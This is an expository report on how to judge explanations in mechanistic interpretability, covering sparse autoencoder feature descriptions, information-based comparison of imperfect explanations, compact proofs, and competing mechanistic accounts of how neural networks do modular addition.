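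Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. The features came from a dictionary of a million made for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who didn't know which texts had failed to activate the feature, rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from real activating texts, compared with 83 percent for real activating texts themselves.

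This is a fairly good result, since 94 percent of the interpretable features passed the halfway mark. However, Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones and those that stopped responding when a passage was shortened, so the remaining features are probably simpler than average. They also found that features in larger dictionaries are less reliable on average. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

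Other recent work also finds labels that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an earlier system had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because it responded specifically to the programming language Dart. Another feature, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In an informal check for *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about half of the sampled features had nearly perfect descriptions, and the other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees. *FADE* (2025) recommends four measures, including the feature's effect on the model's output, because any single measure can mislead.

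A score can be high even when the judge doesn't use the description. On the website Neuronpedia, a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit a feature's description. The site crops most passages so that the feature's strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 random features, where guessing would give 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

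Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the site's code. Under a more cautious assumption about where they fell, the rule scored 0.880, which wasn't a clear win. There was no sign that the language models had exploited the shortcut, though only 16 passages per model could have revealed it. On passages cropped at random, one scoring system's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it used the correct descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The descriptions therefore contain information, but far less than a high score on the cropped passages might suggest.

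### Links with exceptions

If descriptions like these are typical, a useful standard must let us compare links that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a model completes each of 1,000 prompts with one of two words, and we initially consider both words equally likely. We then lack 1,000 bits of information, one for each prompt. Link A covers 100 prompts and is right about all of them. Link B covers 600 and is right about 570.

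Entailment can't rank A and B, even if B covers every prompt that A does. The earlier proof that a less detailed antecedent gives a stronger link assumed that neither link has exceptions. The claim that B is right for 95 percent of its 600 prompts would still be true if all 30 exceptions were among A's 100 prompts, and A would then be wrong 30 times. So B doesn't entail A. A doesn't entail B either, because at least 500 of B's prompts are outside A's coverage. Ranking by coverage would favour B, but it would also favour a link that covered all 1,000 prompts and was right only half the time, which would be no better than guessing.

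Counting the uncertainty that each link leaves works better. If a link is wrong about a share p of the prompts it covers, and we don't know which ones, the remaining uncertainty per covered prompt is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

h(p) is 0 for a link that is always right and 1 for one that is right half the time. For B, p is 0.05 and h(p) is about 0.286.

| What we know | Bits left on uncovered prompts | Bits left on covered prompts | Total |
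|---|---|---|---|
| Neither link | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| B | 400 | 600 × 0.286 = 172 | 572 |
| Both, if B covers all of A's prompts | 400 | 500 × 0.327 = 164 | 564 |

B is much more informative than A, and would still be more informative if it were wrong about 158 of its 600 prompts. Bradley would combine the two, which is slightly better than using B alone. But A removes 100 bits by itself and only 8 when we already have B, so the value of a link depends on what else we know.

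However, for a prompt that both links cover, A is better because only A leaves no doubt about the answer. Clarke's distinction between helping with more cases and explaining each case better applies here too. The count also treats every mistake alike, but someone who wants to know when a model will refuse a dangerous request might accept much less coverage in return for fewer errors.

Listing B's 30 exceptions would remove its errors. But specifying which 30 of the 600 prompts are exceptions takes about 168 bits, almost as many as the 172 bits of uncertainty the list would remove. If all 30 exceptions were questions, adding "unless the prompt is a question" would remove the same uncertainty in a few words. This gives a reason to object to lists that logical strength didn't provide, but only if longer explanations are judged worse.

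### The explanatory virtues framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put accuracy, generality and length into a single framework for interpretability. They draw on Bayesian probability, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories, David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and the laws that Hempel and Oppenheim required. These are their main definitions for an explanation E, slightly simplified:

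| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability that E gives to the data it was built to fit |
| Fruitfulness | The probability that E gives to new data |
| Precision | The average logarithm of the probability that E gives to the data, over the data we should expect if E is true |
| Co-explanation | The logarithm of (the probability of all the data together ÷ the product of the probabilities of the separate items) |
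| Unification | The average co-explanation, over the data we should expect if E is true |
| Conciseness | The description length of E: the number of bits needed to state it, given what we already know |
| Being hard to vary | No small change to E would increase log accuracy minus complexity |

Their definition of accuracy gives the same ranking for the 1,000 prompts. If A assigns probability 1 to each answer it covers, B assigns 0.95, and both assign 0.5 to each answer they don't cover, the base-2 logarithm of accuracy is −900 for A and about −572 for B. These are the earlier totals with a minus sign. If somebody presents B as having no exceptions, its accuracy drops to zero, because it then assigns probability 0 to 30 answers that occurred.

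Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of precision is close to Bradley's logical strength, though they don't discuss him. If an explanation leaves N outcomes open and treats them as equally likely, its precision is −log N. A claim that entails another without being equivalent to it leaves fewer outcomes open, so it is more precise. Unlike entailment, precision can also compare claims that are logically independent or have exceptions, which is part of what Bradley's account needs.

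The formula for unification works less well. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to know the capitals of both Texas and California or neither. Each correct answer then has a probability of ½, and so does getting both right. The product of the separate probabilities is ¼, so co-explanation is log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. It is positive because one answer gives us information about the other.

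The rule that the model names the right capital for every state gives each answer a probability of 1 and all fifty together a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is log₂ (1 ÷ 1) = 0. Yet this rule seems to unify the model's answers better than anything else we have considered. It scores zero because the formula measures how far some answers make others more likely, and answers that are already certain can't become more likely. Bradley's comparison of links captures the rule's generality better.

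An explanation can be short without being easy to understand. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that understanding involves compression, since a good explanation exploits regularities in the data. They add that compression isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

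### Strength and truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their explanatory virtues "truth-conducive", meaning that an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bradley denies that this holds for strength.

Some of their virtues are clearly evidence of truth. An explanation becomes more credible when it correctly predicts new data, and many philosophers think a simple explanation is more credible too. They disagree with Bradley about precision. The argument for counting precision as evidence is that a precise claim gains more credibility from passing a test. Suppose one researcher thinks a model names the right capital for any state, and another thinks it picks one of the fifty state capitals at random. We consider the second theory ten times as likely. The model is then asked for California's capital and answers "Sacramento". The first theory gave that answer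 a probability of 1 and the second gave it 1 in 50, so the first is now five times as likely as the second.

But these theories are rivals, and neither entails the other, whereas Bradley was talking about pairs in which one claim entails the other. For example, the claim that the model names the right capital for every state entails the claim that it does so for Texas and California, so no evidence can make the broader claim more probable than the narrower one.

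Two rival explanations with the same accuracy and the same prior probability are equally likely to be true, even if one is more precise. This follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of an explanation after we see the data is proportional to its accuracy multiplied by its prior probability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list both of these as separate virtues. In the example, the precise theory gained support because it gave a higher probability to the answer we observed, and it would have been refuted if the model had said "Albany".

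Bradley therefore seems right about strength and its counterpart, precision. His view also fits a common situation in interpretability, where a researcher has tested a few prompts and wants to state a conclusion. A general conclusion would be more valuable if true, but the few prompts give us less reason to believe it than a narrower one.

### Verdicts on four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to grade methods by the virtues that each one encourages:

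| Method | What they credit | What they criticise |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which groups inputs or activations and treats each as a typical member of its group | Testable, and can be made as simple as one likes | Gives no causal steps and may generalise poorly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accuracy, simplicity and testing on new data | Easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the output |
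| Circuits | Causal steps that interventions can test | Little to connect one circuit with another, and few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Measures accuracy and simplicity directly, and rewards precise causal explanations | Hard to apply to much larger models |

They also conclude that the "straightforward explanation", their term for a complete record of the computation on one input, is valid but not good. This is the same as explaining "Austin" by exact activations. They find it accurate, precise, causal and testable, but it is extremely long, predicts nothing new, treats each input separately and is easy to vary, because a small change to one weight typically wouldn't affect the model's performance.

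Apart from the length, these faults are mostly in the link. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade an explanation as a whole, but Bradley would keep this record as the base and replace only the link.

Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder's explanations by how few features are active at once, which encourages them to make the dictionary bigger. Ayonrinde and others proposed in 2024 measuring description length instead. Identifying one feature takes about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million features and 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536. Leaving aside how strongly each feature is active, ten features from the large dictionary take about 200 bits, while twelve from the small one take 192. The small dictionary gives the shorter description even though more of its features are active. Tian and colleagues also found that features in larger dictionaries are less reliable, which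 is another reason not to judge a dictionary by the number of active features alone.

Researchers commonly judge a circuit by three criteria. It should produce the same output as the model, still behave like the model when researchers remove the same parts from both, and contain nothing unnecessary. These criteria can conflict, because adding a part that matters only slightly brings the circuit's output closer to the model's but also makes the circuit larger. An explanation gets no credit under any of them for using the same parts for several tasks.

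### Compact proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and length together. They turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, a program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns this guaranteed minimum. The researchers then measure how close the minimum is to the network's real accuracy, which they call tightness, and how much computation it takes to check the proof, which they call compactness.

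A network's accuracy can always be proved without understanding the network, by running it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0 percent takes no work, and the guarantee is worthless. A good explanation allows a short proof that guarantees something close to the exact accuracy.

A hypothetical network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and has to output the larger. Its weights show that it scores each number and outputs the one with the higher score. Every score is within 0.4 of its number, except that 17 scores 18.2. Since 18 scores 18.1, the network wrongly picks 17 over 18, whichever comes first. It is right on the other 9,998 of the 10,000 possible pairs.

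| What the proof uses | Steps to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works | 10,000 | 99.98% (exact) |
| Each score is within 1.2 of the number | 100 | 96.06% |
| Each score is within 0.4 of the number, except that 17's is within 1.2 | 100 | 99.96% |
| Only the order of the scores matters | Fewer than 700 | 99.98% (exact) |

In the second row, two scores could be off by a total of 2.4, so the proof guarantees a correct answer only if the numbers are equal or at least 3 apart. That leaves out 394 pairs. A proof that mentions the exception for 17 leaves out only four pairs (17 with 16 or 18, in either order) and takes hardly any more work, so it is a clear improvement. The last proof sorts the hundred scores and counts the pairs in the wrong order. It ignores how close each score is to its number, which doesn't affect the answer, and gives the exact accuracy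 with far less work than running every pair.

Gross and colleagues found a similar relationship in real networks. More faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees and more efficient proofs, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Such proofs offer a practical way to measure how informative an explanation is for a given amount of computation. They also allow for exceptions without treating the whole explanation as false, since an inaccurate claim about the weights has to include a margin of error, and a larger margin lowers the guarantee.

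A guarantee about average accuracy doesn't explain any single output, though. In the example, the second proof shows that the network is right on at least 96.06 percent of pairs, but not whether it is right about 17 and 18. Explaining the network's mistake on that pair requires the two scores, which belong in the base.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Compact proofs are especially useful when researchers disagree about how a network works. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, and addition on a clock face is a simpler example. Researchers have trained small networks to take two operations from a group and output their combination.

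Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed how neural networks combine operations in a mathematical group. Chughtai's group explained it with representations, which replace each operation with a matrix so that combining operations becomes multiplying matrices. Stander's group explained it with cosets, which are equal-sized classes of operations built from a smaller group inside the larger one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that both accounts appeared valid, although their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

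The two vocabularies describe the same thing in the simplest case, which is whether a rearrangement of five objects takes an even or an odd number of swaps. One could represent even rearrangements by +1 and odd ones by −1, and multiply the numbers to see whether a combination is even or odd. One could also sort the rearrangements into two classes of 60 and look up which class a combination falls into. A network that tracked this property would fit both descriptions. More complicated matrices don't simply sort rearrangements into classes, so the two descriptions can then differ about what the network computes on the way to its answer.

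Comparing answers can't settle such a dispute, because both mechanisms are meant to give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation matches the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the activations at each step. They argue that every model has a unique ideal explanation. But Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect readings for small networks, which makes this claim hard to accept without further restrictions on what counts as an explanation.

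Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) took up the dispute about groups in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They looked for an account that would unify the earlier ones and used compact proofs to check it. A proof can help because it can't rely on a false statement about the weights. If an account implies that certain weights are equal and they aren't, the proof has to allow for the difference, which weakens its guarantee. If the account misdescribes the network badly enough, the proof may guarantee nothing beyond what one could prove without the account.

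The comparison is better at supporting an account than at refuting one. A tight guarantee from a short proof shows that the account captures something true about the weights. A poor guarantee could mean that the account is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that nobody has found a good way to turn it into a proof. Two accounts of the same network could also both lead to good proofs by using different regularities in it.

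### Larger models

A language model can't be tested on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so any guarantee about the model's behaviour on all of them has to come from an explanation. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi described getting informative guarantees for much larger models as an open problem. The difficulty they mention is noise, which arises because a network stores many concepts in the same neurons and each concept slightly disturbs the others.

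Small disturbances weaken a proof about a model much more than they affect the model's output. Suppose an explanation gets each of 10,000 contributions to an answer wrong by 0.01, in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 1. But a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 100. If the correct answer leads by 5, the explanation will almost always predict it, but the proof can't guarantee that prediction in any single case.

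Jaburi and others have proposed fine-tuning a network so that it matches its explanation more closely. That should reduce the errors, but any guarantee would apply to the fine-tuned network. To draw conclusions about the original, researchers would also have to show that fine-tuning hadn't changed how the network works.

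## Modular addition explained at four levels

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. People do it with 12 when they work out that a five-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 3. A network that does it with 113 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112. Given 100 and 20, it should output 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. Unlike a language model, this network is easy to test on every possible input, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769.

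Researchers have explained networks trained on modular addition at four levels: the weights and the arithmetic done with them, a particular mechanism that uses sines and cosines, a more abstract algorithm meant to cover several such mechanisms, and the statement that the network adds. None of the researchers ranks these explanations by how much detail they omit or by the logical strength of their links. This report therefore applies the philosophers' criteria to a new case when it judges each level, and the researchers might not accept its verdicts.

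### Weights and rotations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs. The model has about 227,000 weights, and six short equations specify how to combine them. At this level, the explanation of why the model answers 7 when given 100 and 20 is a list of the vectors for the two numbers, the attention patterns of four heads, the activations of 512 neurons, and 113 output scores, of which the score for 7 is the highest.

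The trained network makes no mistakes. Its average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer) was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the pairs left out of training, and a single wrong answer would have made the average at least 300 times larger.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the weights place the numbers on circles and add by rotating. The clock sum 10 + 5 shows the steps, with one circle on which each hour takes up 30 degrees:

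1. Look up the two positions. The number 10 is at 300°, where the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.866. The number 5 is at 150°, where the cosine is −0.866 and the sine is 0.5.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle from those four values. The cosine is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0, and the sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.
3. Score each possible answer c as 0 × cos(30° × c) + 1 × sin(30° × c). The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.866 and 9 scores −1.
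4. Output the answer with the highest score, which is 3.

In the larger network, a circle of frequency k puts the number a at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The score for c on that circle is then

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches 1 only at the correct answer. One circle would be enough in principle, but the runner-up would score 0.998. The network uses five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. An answer that comes close on one circle usually does badly on another. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

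The evidence for this account is unusually good. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, capture almost everything in the weights that lead from the neurons to the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, each result was close to a multiple of the cosine or sine of w(a + b). Removing any one frequency from the output scores damaged performance, and removing the ten directions made the network worse than random guessing.

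Removing all the *other* frequencies improved the network, reducing its loss by 70 percent. A formula with only the five cosines also had a lower loss than the network, although it accounted for just 95 percent of the variation in the scores. The formula therefore gets all the answers right even though its scores are slightly off. What it leaves out is a very clear example of detail to omit, for someone who thinks explanations should omit whatever made no difference.

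### Clocks and pizzas

The second step, combining the two angles, requires multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks avoid this. They trained transformers on remainders after division by 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant. They concluded that the first kind add angles, as a clock does, and the second kind use a different method, which they named the pizza.

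A pizza network averages the two positions instead of adding their angles. For 10 + 5 on the clock face, the average is the point (−0.18, −0.18), which lies inside the circle in the direction 225°, halfway between 150° and 300°. Doubling that direction gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The score for an answer c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. It is 0.26 for 10 + 5 but 0.97 for 1 + 2, so the same answer, 3, gets a much lower score in the first case. For 10 + 4 the factor is zero, because the two numbers are opposite each other on the face and their average is the centre, which has no direction. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs remain difficult. Several circles help, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not nearly opposite on another.

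Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with constant attention. Its score for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent. With three circles it answered 91 percent of the sums correctly, whereas a network with ordinary attention got all of them right.

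In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the division between clock and pizza networks. They downloaded one of each that Zhong's group had trained and examined the inputs to the neurons. If attention had already added the angles in the clock network, the points for all the input pairs should have formed a circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as they do when a network adds or averages the positions. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave very similar results for the two designs, and the researchers concluded that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice.

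This is strong evidence against the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, partly because it comes from their own networks. But it does not explain why the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85 on their 0-to-1 measure of how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. Networks that start the same way may differ later. The objection also applies less to the account in Nanda and colleagues, in which attention and the MLP layer combine the angles jointly, so attention does not have to finish the step alone.

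Other researchers haven't settled on one view. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still treats the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures reach. The circles are less controversial, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity across studies of the task.

### One algorithm for all of them

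McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one template. The template is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to split a large remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

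The theorem can't split 113, because 113 is prime. But on the circle of frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 8 and 105, a little less to 16 and 97, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an "approximate coset". Knowing which approximate coset contains the answer is like knowing its remainder only roughly, and combining this information from a few circles leaves only one good candidate. In the template, the network uses a few random frequencies, their number roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and its neurons pick out the approximate cosets that contain the answer.

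To test it, they trained networks with one to four layers on many moduli and replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. The networks kept perfect accuracy over a wide range of settings. In the first layer, the fit needed only a wave in a plus a wave in b for every network design. In the deeper layers of transformers, it also needed a wave in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders.

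*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the part about waves. The researchers trained attention-free networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and found that each neuron used a single frequency. The neurons on each circle were spread evenly around it, so their errors cancelled, which the researchers compare to majority voting. But these networks used all 11 possible frequencies, so the template's claim that a few are enough doesn't describe every network. McCracken and colleagues expect this exception in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings.

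"Approximate coset" is a permissive term. Its definition allows the run of neighbours to be any length, even the whole circle. A wave that peaks at 0 on the circle of frequency 14 is positive for 57 of the 113 numbers. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every wave satisfies their theorem that neurons activate on approximate cosets, and they credit this to a powerful definition. The experiments provide the substantive evidence, because they could have shown that the neurons didn't follow waves at all.

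The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. The networks often learned only one frequency that fitted and several that didn't, so they loosened the concept. This was reasonable given the data, but it made the hypothesis harder to refute.

### Four explanations of one answer

Each level can explain why Nanda's network outputs 7 for 100 and 20. The base could be the same every time, namely the input and all the activations on this run, as Bradley recommends in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*. The bridge and the link change:

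| Level | Bridge | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None, except that the position of the highest score stands for the number 7 | Whenever this network has exactly these activations, it outputs 7 |
| Rotations | Ten directions in the activations stand for the cosine and sine of the total on five circles | If the ten values are those of a total s, the network outputs the remainder of s |
| Approximate remainders | Each group of neurons with the same frequency marks out numbers near the answer on its circle | If only one number is near the centre of what every group marks out, the network outputs that number |
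| Addition | The two input tokens stand for 100 and 20 | For any two numbers, the network outputs the remainder of their sum |

Someone who prefers less detail would also shorten the base. At the level of rotations, it would need only the ten values. At the level of addition, it would include only the fact that the inputs' sum had remainder 7, without specifying 100 and 20, because 112 other pairs would have given the same answer.

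The bridges are also less certain in the middle of the table. Anyone can check which token stands for 100, because the researchers assigned it, but the claim that a direction stands for a cosine could have been false, and Nanda and colleagues tested it on all the pairs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the sines and cosines as a way to carry out rotations. On that view, "rotation" would be a slightly higher level still, with trigonometry as its bridge.

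### More inputs or more networks

A link can be general because it covers many inputs to one network or because it covers many networks, and the two are easy to confuse. Clarke drew the same distinction for the drug mescaline, where a generalisation could cover more doses or more kinds of animal.

The bottom-level explanation, from exact activations, covers only one pair of inputs, while the other three cover every pair. For someone who considers all 113 answers equally likely for each pair, the bottom-level explanation supplies about 6.8 bits of information. The rule that the network adds determines all 12,769 answers, or about 87,000 bits. The explanations in terms of rotations and approximate remainders determine the same answers, so moving up from them to addition doesn't increase the number of inputs covered.

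Covering every input also doesn't show that an explanation applies to other networks, or even to the same network earlier in training. After about 1,400 rounds of training, Nanda's network had memorised the training pairs but still did badly on the others. If 100 and 20 were among the training pairs, it would have answered 7 both then and at the end of training, but reached that answer in different ways. Over the next 8,000 rounds, the network gradually came to rely on rotations, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Its answers to the training pairs would not have revealed this change either. Nanda and colleagues detected it by removing the five key frequencies and seeing the network get worse on pairs it had already learned.

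A link meant to apply across networks should leave out the specific frequencies, because they vary between training runs. He, Wang and colleagues trace a neuron's final frequency to its random starting weights. A link about frequency 14 covers few networks, while one about rotations covers many more. The approximate-remainder template covers even more if McCracken and colleagues are right.

But leaving detail out strengthens a link only when the detail was in its "if" part. In the "then" part it has the opposite effect. These two links both mention the template:

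- If a network follows the template, it adds correctly.
- If researchers train a network on this task, it comes to follow the template.

Assume that every clock follows the template. Then, by the entailment proof, the first link is stronger than "if a network is a clock, it adds correctly". The second link is weaker than "if researchers train a network on this task, it becomes a clock", because it is less specific about the network's internals. The old claim that all such networks are clocks appears to be false. Moving to the template made the claim about training more likely to be true by making it less informative.

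The first link isn't quite universal either, because a network could have an unlucky set of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on this risk. For a modulus of 113, it implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90 percent chance of putting the right answer ahead by a tenth of the maximum score. Their claim about training becomes more specific when it includes how many frequencies to expect, and more specific still when it includes the disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in both designs. By Bradley's standard, both additions are improvements if they are true.

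### What each criterion recommends

For the question "why 7 rather than some other number?", the two criteria compare the levels like this:

| Comparison | Leaving detail out | Logical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or rotations | Rotations | Rotations in the link, but the activations stay in the base |
| Rotations or approximate remainders | Approximate remainders | Approximate remainders for linking mechanism to answer; rotations, where true, for saying what training produces |
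| Approximate remainders or addition | Addition | Equal over inputs; approximate remainders say more about the inside |

They agree most clearly on rejecting the link from exact activations, as they did for "Austin". They also agree that an explanation meant for many networks shouldn't name the five frequencies.

Under proportionality, the explanation would leave out the numbers 100 and 20, whereas Bradley would keep them, along with every activation. His base does little harm here, because the link already shows that only the remainder of the sum mattered. But it also adds little, since someone who understands the link learns nothing more about why the answer was 7 from the activation of neuron 300.

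Only versions of the omission view that reward wide application, such as Weslake's, favour the addition explanation. Woodward's version favours explanations that show what would have changed the outcome, and the rotation account does this in cases where the statement "it adds" can't. For instance, it predicts that the network will do worse without frequency 14 and slightly better without frequency 15. Bradley's criterion favours the rotation account for a similar reason: the account's links cover interventions as well as ordinary inputs. So part of the disagreement here is among defenders of omission.

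An explanation may need details for one question that it can omit for another. Suppose someone asks why a pizza network gives the right answer a lower score for one pair of inputs than for another pair with the same sum. The difference between the two numbers in each pair then matters. Saying that the network adds doesn't help, because it answers correctly in both cases. The approximate-remainder template doesn't help much either, unless it specifies how the neurons combine their clues. Even someone who prefers to omit such detail would need the pizza formula to answer this question.

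### Is "it adds" an empty label?

"Adds" is a functional term, so the top-level statement could be as empty as a dormitive power. Whether it is depends on what the link covers. "Any network that adds outputs 7 for 100 and 20" covers every possible network, but it follows from arithmetic and the meaning of "adds". "Nanda's network adds" covers only one network and could easily have been false, as it was earlier in that network's training.

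The second statement can also be identified without the effect it is supposed to explain. A researcher could run the other 12,768 pairs, conclude that the network adds, and correctly predict 7 for 100 and 20, which shows that the 7 was part of a pattern. This is a real explanation, but a thin one, because "it adds" would also describe a table with 12,769 memorised entries. It doesn't show whether the network worked out the sum or looked it up.

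We learn more from a claim that links training to addition. "A network trained in this way comes to add" is true of many networks and doesn't follow from any definition. It also has informative exceptions, since Nanda's networks failed to generalise from part of the pairs unless training penalised large weights or included some other form of regularisation. On balance, the top level isn't an empty label if it refers to a particular network or method of training, but it becomes one if the networks are grouped only by the fact that they add.

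McCracken and colleagues place their template at the computational level, the highest in Marr's scheme. That seems wrong, because combining remainder clues is a procedure, like carrying digits in the cash register, and therefore algorithmic. If the template only stated what the networks compute, it would unify them no more than saying that they all add.

### What changes with language models

These comparisons are clean partly because researchers can check every answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) looks for shorter explanations of how the neurons compute the answers, in the spirit of compact proofs, but nobody needs those explanations to find out whether the answers are correct. Researchers can also train hundreds of small networks to see which claims hold for all of them, which they can't do with large language models. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took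 a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits on harder tasks.

The mechanism may not carry over either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with public weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months on a circle, it does not rotate around that circle in steps of a twelfth. It does the addition using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers.

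Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving activations between prompts. Inserting activations from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Inserting activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum tended to make it answer 14. The same 28 neurons in one layer contribute to addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A link about these neurons therefore covers several tasks, while a link about the circle of months would have covered only one and been wrong about how the model does it.

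The top-level explanation, that the model adds months correctly, has exceptions. Llama answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly when the number of months to add was 12 or fewer, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. The step-by-step explanation is more useful for understanding those errors. When the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transferred activations still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, here June.
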